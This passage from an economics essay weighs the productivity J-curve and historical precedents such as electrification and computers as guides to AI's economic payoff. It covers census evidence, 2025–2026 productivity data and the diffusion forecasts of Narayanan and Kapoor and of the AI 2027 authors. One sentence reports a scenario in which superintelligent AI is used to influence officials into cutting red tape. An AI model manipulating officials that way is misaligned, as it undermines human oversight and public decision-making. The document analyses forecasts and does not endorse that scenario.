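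The missing growth was also much larger than the change in the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that GDP at the end of 2017 would have been $3.46 trillion, or about 17%, higher if measured TFP had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. The gap widened by only about 4% over the same period, which would account for less than a quarter of the missing GDP, even ignoring the hidden investment of the 1990s.

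Other corrections to the statistics lead to a similar conclusion. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that their adjustments made the slowdown in labour productivity larger and had only a modest effect on the slowdown in TFP.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they assumed the same λ/z throughout. If each dollar of software has required more training and reorganisation in recent years than in the 1990s, the adjustment should be larger after 2004. This is possible, but they offer no evidence of it. They also point out, correctly, that hidden capital can be large without explaining the slowdown.

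### Why a dip proves little

The J-curve predicts weak productivity growth during heavy investment, but the same thing would happen if firms were spending heavily on a technology that did not work. Another explanation is Robert Gordon's pessimistic view that the promise of digital technology was never well founded.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a productivity dip is 80% likely whether a technology will eventually pay off or disappoint. Seeing the dip should not change the forecaster's opinion of the technology. If a dip is more likely when a technology will disappoint, seeing one is mild evidence against the technology. It is therefore a mistake to cite weak productivity figures as a sign that large gains are coming.

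The formula can at least rule out some claims. If firms spend 0.1% of output on a technology and that investment is growing 20 percentage points faster than capital, understating growth by one point would require $50 of hidden investment for every recorded dollar. That is far above the high estimates for computers, so a one-point dip in measured growth would need another cause.

Evidence about individual firms is more useful than the national dip for testing the J-curve. If the model is right, firms that spent early on training and redesign should later outperform similar firms that bought the same equipment without reorganising. Research on computers found some of this pattern but had trouble separating the effects of reorganisation from those of good management. Records of how much time employees spend on training and redesign would also help, because they do not depend on investors' hopes.

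Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a statistical test of whether a technology is general-purpose. If investment in it does not generate economically significant intangible capital, they would not count it as general-purpose at that time. The test could exclude some weak candidates, but a technology could pass during a stock-market bubble, when investors pay for assets that will turn out to be worth little.

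The model can be tested more strictly in the later phase, when investment is growing more slowly than the capital stock and the model predicts that official figures will overstate growth. If firms stop increasing their spending and measured productivity still does not improve over the following years, hidden investment becomes a weak explanation. While spending is still accelerating, proponents can attribute almost any disappointing figure to investment in unmeasured assets. Anyone forecasting from the J-curve should therefore state in advance when the gains should appear and how large they should be.

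## Testing the J-curve on AI, 2017 to 2026

American factories that used AI before 2022 tended to lose productivity at first, and some later grew faster than other factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases this finding on confidential US Census Bureau records. It is the closest thing to a direct test of the J-curve on AI, but it isn't independent, because its co-author Erik Brynjolfsson helped devise the J-curve.

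### Factories before ChatGPT

In 2021 a mandatory census survey asked plant managers whether they used AI for six tasks, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. It also asked about particular technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI, and most of those used little.

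The economists combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. They compared plants' productivity, controlling for size, other digital technology and many other characteristics. TFP was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ) of extra AI use. They also compared each of about 55,000 manufacturing firms with its own past, using results from 2012 to 2017. The average effect was negative across a range of methods.

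Simple comparisons can mislead because plants choose whether to adopt AI. A struggling plant might buy AI in the hope of recovering, for example, which would make AI look harmful even if it had no effect. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a plant adopts AI but should not otherwise affect its productivity. Their variable was based on whether a lack of AI skills had held the plant back. With this method, the estimated loss rose to about 44%.

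That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the skills, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard it as typical. It is hard to believe even for those plants. Such estimates can be far too large if the instrument only weakly influences adoption or affects productivity in some other way, and a plant with plenty of AI expertise probably differs from other plants in more than its use of AI. The evidence that plants lost productivity is much stronger than the evidence on how much they lost.

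Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, and their profits fell at first. Half-finished goods pile up when one step in a process changes before the next is ready. McElheran and colleagues suggest that some plants might also run an old production line as a backup until they trust the new one, much as early electric factories kept their steam engines.

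Older plants accounted for much of the loss. About half of their fall in TFP was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of performance targets. At a car factory in an earlier study, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that engineers could fix them for everyone. Old plants have had decades to build up habits like these, which a new AI system can disrupt. Young firms, with fewer such habits to lose, did better, and start-ups that were trying to grow did better still.

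A plant that abandons a good system of problem-solving loses an asset, and its productivity really falls. The original J-curve model instead treats much of the dip as an accounting error, caused by investment that goes uncounted. McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement". Their results support the shape of the curve better than they support the usual explanation that the dip is mismeasured.

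The evidence of recovery is weaker. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These comparisons leave out businesses that closed, including any that closed partly because of AI. The economists also did not know the year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022. They measured the loss in TFP and the later gain in labour productivity, so they did not track one set of plants through both the decline and the recovery.

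The abstract of an earlier Census Bureau version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* reported "causal evidence" of J-curve-shaped returns. The December 2025 abstract no longer uses that phrase.

A firm may also lose less overall than the losses at one of its plants suggest. Plants without AI had 40% higher labour productivity if they belonged to a firm that used AI elsewhere, possibly because lessons from one factory help the others. This estimate also comes from an instrumental variable and is as doubtful as the 44%.

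The survey covered systems that predict machine failures or spot scratches on parts, not language models like ChatGPT. Installing those systems can mean changing a production line, whereas an office can start using a language model in an afternoon. The office's productivity dip should be shallower as a result, but its gain should also be smaller if nobody changes how the office works. The safest lesson to carry over to language models is that old firms with effective routines have the most to lose from changing them.

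If early adopters did recover, their gains have not yet done much for American manufacturing as a whole. Labour productivity in the sector grew by only 0.5% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* release of 3 September 2026.

### The claim of a take-off in 2025

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI had begun to appear in national statistics. He calculated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double its 1.4% average over the previous decade. He wrote that the country was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". Ma (2026) describes his reasoning in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Official statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters were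 tracking economic growth at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. If fewer people than first estimated had produced that much, output per hour must have risen quickly.

Brynjolfsson said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. He also co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses introduce AI (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*).

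The official figures, all for businesses outside farming, have come in lower than his.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (%) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025, first estimate | 1.9 |
| 2024 to 2025, first estimate | 2.2 |
| 2024 to 2025, revised | 2.1 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025, revised | 2.5 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 2.1 |

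The 1.9% comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release of 8 January, the latest official reading when Brynjolfsson wrote. CME Group's *US* economic calendar gives the 2.2%, along with 3.0% for 2024, so growth slowed in the year the harvest was said to have begun.

Brynjolfsson was right that the job revisions would raise measured productivity. In its 5 March release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) cut its estimates of hours worked and left output unchanged. But the cuts began in the second quarter of 2024, so they raised productivity in both 2024 and 2025 and added less to growth between those years than cuts to 2025 alone would have.

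Fourth-quarter growth was also weaker than he expected. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 2.8%, then lowered it to 1.8%, with business output growing at only 1.5%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The 2.8% estimate would have put growth over the four quarters close to his 2.7%. The revised four-quarter figure of 2.5% is still higher than the annual average because it measures growth from the start of the year to the end, and most of 2025's growth came after a poor first quarter.

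Productivity growth slowed to an annual rate of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau first put second-quarter growth at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%, as The Tribune reports. The third quarter's preliminary 3.6% may rise as well. On 25 November the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). If the whole revision comes from nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and hours stay the same, productivity growth in the quarter would rise by about 1.2 points to 4.8%, and growth over the year would rise from 2.1% to roughly 2.4%.

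Even 2.4% growth would not be extraordinary, because American productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947. The recent figures look impressive mainly in comparison with 2007 to 2019, when productivity grew by 1.5% a year.

The timing is another problem for AI as the explanation. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and, using the figures available in January 2026, puts growth since then at 2.7% a year. ChatGPT was only weeks old when the acceleration began, so hardly any firm could have reorganised around it. This fits the view of Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve that the pickup has older causes and that AI has added little so far. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects, and think growth could increase over the next several years as firms learn to use it. AI could also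 have since replaced the original cause of the faster growth, but national figures cannot separate the two.

### What the utilisation adjustment removes

The more serious challenge to the take-off is that the San Francisco Fed put utilisation-adjusted TFP growth at 0.07% in the year to early 2026, when labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

Suppose a café's three staff normally serve 40 customers an hour but serve 60 during a festival. Output per hour rises by half, with the same coffee machine and the same number of paid hours. Ordinary growth accounting attributes the increase to TFP, although the café hasn't improved its methods and will be back to 40 customers an hour next week. The adjustment is meant to remove such changes in how hard firms work their staff and equipment, while keeping any lasting improvement in how the café makes coffee.

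The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ordinary measure of TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025, so the adjustment may have removed about 0.7 points, though the periods and methods differ. The adjustment is an estimate, because nobody can observe effort across a whole economy. An error of a few tenths of a point in a single year would not be surprising, and that is nearly as large as the half-point a year that St. Louis Fed researchers had attributed to generative AI. An error of that size could hide a small contribution from AI, but the 0.07% is still good evidence against a big technology boom.

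CSIS, the think tank that cites the 0.07%, proposes another cause for the rise in labour productivity. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (July 2026), the economist Philip Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly. They later let these workers go or did not replace those who left. Output continued to grow at about its pre-pandemic rate, while growth in labour input fell by 1.3 percentage points a year. A firm can shed its surplus staff only once, so these gains would not continue.

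Luck presents the utilisation figures as independent support, but the two explanations overlap. When a firm lets idle workers go, those who remain are busier on average, and the utilisation adjustment should remove this sort of change.

He also compares the recent period with the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, when output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. After 2022, productivity rose mainly because hours grew so slowly. He overstates the point when he writes that hours are falling, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that hours worked in business rose by 0.3% in 2025 and by 0.4% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. But hours have barely grown, and slow growth in hours can have causes other than AI.

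The third quarter of 2026 looks a little more like the 1990s. Business output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the first estimate, before GDP was revised upward. One quarter cannot overturn Luck's argument, which rests on several years of data, but it does show the strong output growth that had been missing. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs website, had already interpreted the second-quarter figures as an emerging structural shift, because businesses had been producing more from roughly the same hours for two years. Under Luck's explanation, we would also expect that pattern as long as firms still have surplus staff to shed, but this becomes harder to believe with each further year.

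The disagreement affects public budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began assuming in its forecast that AI would raise productivity. Luck calculates that if the labour-driven part of the recent acceleration proves temporary, the federal government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

### Industries and executives

If AI caused the acceleration, productivity should have sped up most in the industries that use AI heavily. Luck tested this with six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity sped up through 2024, or which industries cut labour most after 2022. His measure of surplus staff did predict the cuts, even when he controlled for the AI measures.

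That result is less decisive than it looks, because an industry with unusually many workers in 2021, for whatever reason, will tend to have fewer later as it returns to normal. Errors in the 2021 data would produce the same pattern. The finding that AI exposure predicted nothing is more informative, but the industry data end in 2024, before Brynjolfsson's supposed take-off. As Luck acknowledges, the test could rule out only effects large enough to show up in industry-wide data.

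In information and communication technology, however, there is some evidence that AI is raising productivity. Ma reports that Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in these industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 although employment fell. He concluded that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth". These firms might be expected to benefit first, since many of them write software and know the tools well. But they also sell AI and the equipment it runs on, so booming demand could raise their output without making other industries more efficient. Making computers and chips also accounted for a good part of the acceleration in productivity in the late 1990s. Brown thinks AI is the better explanation because job cuts continued after firms had corrected their pandemic hiring, but firms can cut jobs for many reasons.

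More than 80% of executives in the four-country survey saw no effect from AI, and some accounts put the share at nearly 90%. Most managers could not distinguish a 1% gain from ordinary changes in sales, so AI may have had modest benefits that they missed. The survey results also count small and large firms equally, unless the researchers weighted the answers by firm size.

The survey counts against the claim that firms are at the bottom of a J-curve. A firm in the middle of an expensive reorganisation ought to notice it. Managers at the factories McElheran studied could hardly have missed the growing piles of half-finished goods and the falling profits. Executives who see no effect, and who seldom use AI themselves, probably haven't begun to reorganise. For many firms that have adopted AI, the costly part of the payoff lag may still lie ahead.

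### Whether the investment phase is over

Under the J-curve formula, official figures overstate TFP growth only when hidden investment grows more slowly than the stock of hidden capital. Head Topics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正*, a Japanese account of the November revision to US GDP, reports that recorded business investment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter of 2026, the third straight quarter above 10%. It links the upward revision mainly to AI. The total capital that businesses use grew by only 2.7% in 2025. If hidden investment has followed the same pattern as recorded investment, official figures are still understating TFP growth, and the investment phase has not ended.

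However, much of the AI investment boom is spending on data centres, which is a poor guide to what the firms using AI are doing. A data centre's cost is largely buildings, chips and cooling equipment, which national accounts already record. Some of the extra spending buys no additional computing, because the boom has pushed up the price of memory chips, as Carollo and colleagues report. The hidden investment that matters most happens at places like insurers and hospitals, where staff spend months changing how they handle claims or records. These firms usually rent AI by subscription, which is a running cost, so they may have almost no recorded AI investment for the formula to multiply.

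A better approach is to put their hidden investment into the formula directly. Suppose, for illustration, that American firms spend 0.5% of output on unrecorded reorganisation for AI, that this spending grows by 50% a year, and that the stock of hidden capital grows by 30%.

0.005 × (50 − 30) = 0.1

Official figures would understate growth by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody could detect.

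Brynjolfsson's 2.7% exceeded the earlier average by 1.3 points. By the same calculation, if hidden investment grew 15 percentage points more slowly than hidden capital, it would have to equal almost 9% of output for overstatement alone to add those 1.3 points. That is far out of proportion to the light use of AI that executives report.

Brynjolfsson may well have used "harvest" more loosely, to mean that firms had begun to get more output from work they did earlier. This can happen while investment is still rising. He says he has found a small group of "power users" who automate whole sequences of tasks and finish in hours what used to take weeks. A few such firms could already be seeing substantial gains while most others have not started to. The combined effect of these few firms on national productivity would be small, which is consistent with most of the evidence to late 2026.

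CSIS notes that the optimists could still be right if statisticians are missing a great deal of intangible capital. Such an omission could explain why capital input grew more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, which would otherwise be odd for a technology boom. Under the J-curve model, statisticians do miss intangible capital, but a large amount would have to come from firms reorganising on a large scale, and the executive survey suggests that few are.

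Anyone testing the J-curve over the next few years will need to separate the builders of data centres from the firms that use them. If construction slows in 2027, recorded investment will grow more slowly than capital, and the formula will seem to predict a payoff from earlier investment even if most insurers and hospitals have not yet changed how they work.

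## How scenario writers turn the precedents into AI futures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known diffusion-first scenario in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but think its economic effects will take decades to arrive. By "normal" they mean that AI will follow the course of earlier general-purpose technologies. They also intend the term as advice, since they think people can and should treat AI as a tool they control.

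### What Narayanan and Kapoor argue

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, divides technological change into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. Its example is software. Researchers invent large language models, and companies turn them into products such as AI code editors. A few people adopt the editors and build simple apps. Extremely personalised software becomes common only in the last stage, when people and organisations adapt. A better model speeds up the beginning of this sequence but may do little for the rest.

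Turning a model into a dependable product can take years even when the method works. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learnt chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data for further improvement, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars practise freely on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect software agents that book travel or deal with customers to face a milder version of the problem. Companies also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process for each industry, or even each firm.

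One example in "AI as Normal Technology" has dated quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that social media companies still needed about a million lines of hand-written code around the machine-learning models that recommend posts. By 2026 Narayanan was saying that AI writes most code.

Some scenario writers give little weight to AI's exam results. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a court filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers can disagree about what a good one looks like, so the tasks where AI would change the profession most are also the hardest to test.

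They also think the usual figures exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, according to a survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But people used AI for just 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The survey's economists thought this would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a 25% gain during the hours when people used AI. Measured in hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

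Their evidence that reorganisation is slow comes from factory electrification. Following David, they write that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station. The gains came after owners redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training.

The redesign of factories is well documented, but most of the forty-year delay passed before the typical factory had adopted dynamos. This matters for AI because many firms already use it. The history of electrification supports a long adoption lag better than it supports the long wait after adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires.

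Narayanan and Kapoor expect innovation and diffusion to form a loop, in which developers learn from each round of use what to build next. The loop took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and they expect the same for AI even if researchers could improve their methods arbitrarily fast. They also doubt that AI will take over most of the economy's work at any one moment, because once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

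Their policy advice follows from the forecast. They expect people to stay in charge of AI and to spend a growing share of their working time controlling it. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and invest in resilience, the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen harms. They oppose drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI because they think these would worsen ordinary problems such as inequality if AI turned out to be normal. A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, notes that this objection doesn't apply to laws against the harms of current AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

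### What they have added since

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. Some people had come to agree with them because OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, was disappointing. The two replied that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about their view. They forecast slow change because of what has to happen after a model exists.

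They also distinguished deployment from diffusion. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but few of them may use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of its users tried them on any given day.

That example also counts against them a little. GPT-5 came with a switch that chose the right model automatically, and use of thinking models then rose dramatically. Better product design removed the obstacle without users having to learn a new habit. Some adoption lags may therefore be much easier to shorten than those that depend on redesigning a factory.

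In the same guide they called their claim weak and almost tautological: AI affects society only through a long chain of causes, most of them outside the laboratory. They said that anyone who accepts this accepts the thesis. The claim is hard to dispute, but someone could agree that firms must build products, retrain staff and change their rules, and still expect them to finish in five years. The prediction that this will take decades needs separate evidence about how long each step takes.

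Narayanan and Kapoor decline to offer dated scenarios of their own. AI 2027, published two weeks before their essay "AI as Normal Technology", is a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development until it far exceeds human abilities. People associated with AI 2027 often ask them what 2027 will look like, and they answer, "Pretty much like the world in 2025." They won't describe 2035 or 2045 because they think political and institutional choices could lead to very different futures. Their position is consistent, but it makes their forecast difficult to test for decades.

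Software engineering offers the best chance of testing these scenarios early, because AI has spread fastest there. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan said that the number of employed software engineers was still growing even though AI wrote most of the code. He divides the job into rough thirds: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and answering for it when it fails. If AI did all the building instantly and the rest took as long as before, an engineer could produce at most 50% more. He finds that engineers now spend the time they save on the other two thirds.

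Narayanan's interviewer, the political scientist Yascha Mounk, asked why new companies could not organise themselves around AI from the start and hand much of the remaining judgement to it. Narayanan agreed that this was a key point of disagreement with his critics. American factories also got the most out of electric motors by starting afresh, since the best electric factories were mostly new buildings. If AI start-ups can take customers from established firms quickly, the slowness of those firms will limit the pace of adoption much less.

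The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the argument but not the half about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI is normal at all. He saw average growth, unemployment below 5% and rising wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable, all of which fit a normal technology. They fit most pace-first scenarios just as well, because in those scenarios the statistics also stay ordinary until AI becomes much more capable.

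Thompson thought that AI misuse might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in May, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow diffusion. A criminal can break into a hospital's computers without first reorganising a company. The risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

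They still prefer resilience to restricting who can have powerful models. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, in their view, and rival states can match the best models within months. They regard American limits on chip exports as a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about.

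The most important clarification of the thesis concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the design of better AI systems. The April 2025 essay treated the speed of research as largely irrelevant. In a footnote to the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But his forecast now assumes that no such discontinuity occurs, and diffusion-first and pace-first writers mainly disagree about whether one will.

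### What each use of a precedent needs

Writers use the history of electrification to predict how many years AI's gains will take to arrive, to explain why those gains depend on reorganisation, and to argue that society will have time to adapt. They often switch between these uses without saying so, though evidence for one may not support another.

Estimating a delay in years requires comparable starting and finishing points, plus enough past cases to show how much the delay varies. The record of general-purpose technologies has neither. Economists have at most three good cases, and adoption lags in general have been getting shorter.

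Firms may have to reorganise before they gain much from AI, as they did with electricity, even if AI's timetable looks nothing like electricity's. Showing this requires evidence that firms which add AI to unchanged work gain little and that firms which redesign the work gain a lot. Research on computers supports this fairly well, and Narayanan's account of software engineering is consistent with it. Predicting a long delay also requires evidence that the redesign will be slow. A factory owner could reasonably wait for an old building to wear out before redesigning, but an accounting firm has no such reason to keep its procedures.

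The claim that people will have time to adapt needs the most evidence, because a slow national average can hide sudden local changes. AT&T took about sixty years to install automatic telephone exchanges, but an operator could lose her job when her town's exchange changed over. Governments also have to use the time. Narayanan told Persuasion that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with social media after its effects became massive. And dangers that don't depend on firms adopting AI, such as cyberattacks, can arrive long before the productivity gains.

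### Putting a date on the payoff

Scenario writers can easily get a precise date by adding a past delay to the year when AI "began", but the date depends heavily on which year they choose. They could choose 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of AI research; 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models; or 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The delay was roughly 40 years for electricity, from the first power stations to the productivity surge of the 1920s, and roughly 24 years for computing, from the microprocessor of 1971 to the productivity revival of 1995.

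| Start of the clock | Payoff after 24 years | Payoff after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2036 | 2052 |
| 2017 | 2041 | 2057 |
| 2022 | 2046 | 2062 |

The payoff could therefore begin anywhere from 2036 to 2062. Ten years of that 26-year range come from the choice of starting date and 16 from the choice of precedent. Someone starting a career in 2026 at 22 would be 32 at the early end and 58 at the late end.

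Comparing the same kind of event each time would be a better method, but it widens the range. Edison's power stations sold a service to the public, as ChatGPT did, so 2022 seems the right match for them, which gives 2062. The first commercial computers, the equivalent event for computing, appeared in the early 1950s, more than forty years before the revival, which would put the payoff from AI after 2062. If we count from the underlying invention instead, the transformer of 2017 might correspond to the microprocessor, which gives 2041, or to Siemens's dynamo of 1866, which came 53 years before the surge and gives 2070.

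Scenario writers could also date AI's start much earlier, to 1956, by which time researchers had adopted the name "artificial intelligence". A forty-year lag from then would end in 1996. Hardly anyone would use 1956 as the start, presumably because they already know that the resulting forecast fails.

The end date for the computer lag is also doubtful. Much of the productivity revival that began in 1995 came from more efficient chipmaking and a rush to buy equipment, so the 24 years don't only reflect the time firms needed to learn to use computers. Averaging the six dates in the table would not give a best guess, because they are calculated from only two cases and leave out the possibility that AI will be faster or slower than both, or will never produce a surge. The dates are mainly useful for checking whether other forecasts are overconfident. Anyone who cites electrification to predict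 a productivity surge in the early 2030s needs a reason to expect it before every date in the table.

### National power and the lead over rivals

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the same history to explain why some countries become more powerful than others. As (Roughly) Daily summarises his argument, a country gains economic leadership by spreading a general-purpose technology through its ordinary industries faster and more widely than its rivals. Inventing the technology or dominating the new industry matters less. He thinks the United States kept its lead over Japan this way, and he gives much of the credit to education and training systems that produce enough people who can work with the technology.

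Ding expects the process to take decades, but his argument doesn't depend much on how many. A country that is ten years ahead of another has an advantage whether the transition takes thirty years or fifty. He does need evidence that countries differ in how well they use the same technology, and there is some. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that American-owned workplaces in Britain got more out of their computers than others did. They attribute this to management, though, while Ding emphasises skills, and a government can expand universities more easily than it can improve management in private firms.

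Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Ding, and he cites them. But a government that accepts Ding's account still has reason to hurry, because its rivals could be pulling ahead for years before their lead appears in productivity figures.

### How pace-first writers handle diffusion

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, answers that slow adoption by ordinary firms hardly affects its scenario. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that bold adopters set the pace, chiefly AI laboratories, governments and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and know their own models well, so they could use AI to speed up AI research until it produced superintelligence, then use that to get past other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. As evidence of adoption elsewhere, the group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several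 times a week, and $800 million of American defence contracts with four AI companies. These figures show that officials have access to AI and that generals want it, but not that either group relies on it for important decisions. The claim about laboratories is stronger. If it is right, the history of electrification is a poor guide to how soon AI will become extremely capable, though it could still help predict when a bakery or furniture factory will change. The group expects robots and refitted factories to take longer.

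Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates the delay in *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He gives no 75% figure because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

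He starts from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. That is roughly consistent with survey data, in which the share of American workers using computers rose 12.8 percentage points between 1984 and 1989. At that pace, going from none to half would take just under 20 years. He then shortens the estimate to ten years for AI because it has so far spread faster than the personal computer by nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies that sell it.

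But the comparison mixes two standards. A worker who typed a few letters a week counted as using a computer, even though the computer was not doing the worker's job. Alexander's gap ends only when AI does half of all knowledge-work jobs, which is a much more demanding test. By that test, the gap for computers would be well over 20 years, if they ever met it, so the personal computer's record gives little support to a median of ten years. Alexander thinks the gap could be shorter still because of self-deployment, in which an AI able to do most office work also installs itself and trains the staff. He thinks regulation is the main reason the gap could be longer, though he notes that it has delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

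Readers of Alexander's site, Astral Codex Ten, tried to turn the estimate into bets. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. One reader multiplied that by the 25% chance of a short enough gap and got a 6% chance that AI will do half of knowledge work by 2030. This assumes the two events are unrelated. If AGI arrives early, progress in general is probably unusually fast, which would also shorten the gap, so the combined chance should be somewhat higher than 6%. Alexander's median date for AGI is 2034, and adding the median gap of ten years gives 2044 as a very rough central date.

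Other readers argued over whether employment would collapse. It need not, even if Alexander is right about the gap, because output could expand and people could concentrate on whatever AI still did badly. His estimate is about who does the work, and predicting unemployment or measured productivity from it would require further assumptions.

Alexander also expects AI to surpass the best human experts soon after AGI, with a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, 50% for less than four and 75% for less than ten. He infers that in most futures superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. This is plausible, but his percentages don't establish it. Even if the time to superhuman AI were independent of the time human-level AI takes to spread, the chance could be anywhere from 44% to 81%, depending on details he doesn't give.

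His median gap looks short beside other estimates, but they time different things.

| Who | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | New AI capabilities transform the economy | Decades |
| Ding | A technology spreads through a country's ordinary industries | Decades |
| Kalyani | A technology spreads across regions, occupations and firms | 20 to 30 years |
| Bloom | A major technology substantially affects the whole economy | More than 10 years |
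| Alexander | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs does half of them | 50% chance of under 10 years |

Alexander's forecast also covers a period that hasn't started, because it begins with an AI that can already do nearly every office job. Narayanan and Kapoor count the years in which people learn to use today's weaker systems. If both are right, AI could spread slowly for many years and then take over half of knowledge work within a decade of AGI.

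### Choosing the precedent

The forecast depends on which historical precedent a writer chooses, even before the writer picks a starting date. Krugman observed in June 2026 that smart commentators, including Azeem Azhar and John Burn-Murdoch, had been "leaning hard" on electrification. He thinks electrification is a good choice because it helped economists understand and predict the late payoff from computers. But he gives equal weight to the great boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and to the computer boom, which faded early.

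The post-war boom makes it harder to infer a technology's effects from growth figures. American output per hour grew as fast in the 1950s and 1960s as in the best years of the computer boom. If an economy can grow that fast without a new general-purpose technology, a surge in 2040 would not prove that AI had finally raised productivity, even if the timing matched the precedents. A defender of the electrical precedent might answer that the post-war boom was a later part of the gains from electricity, since firms and households were still finding uses for motors. In that case the gains lasted about half a century, and the forty-year delay indicates only when they began.

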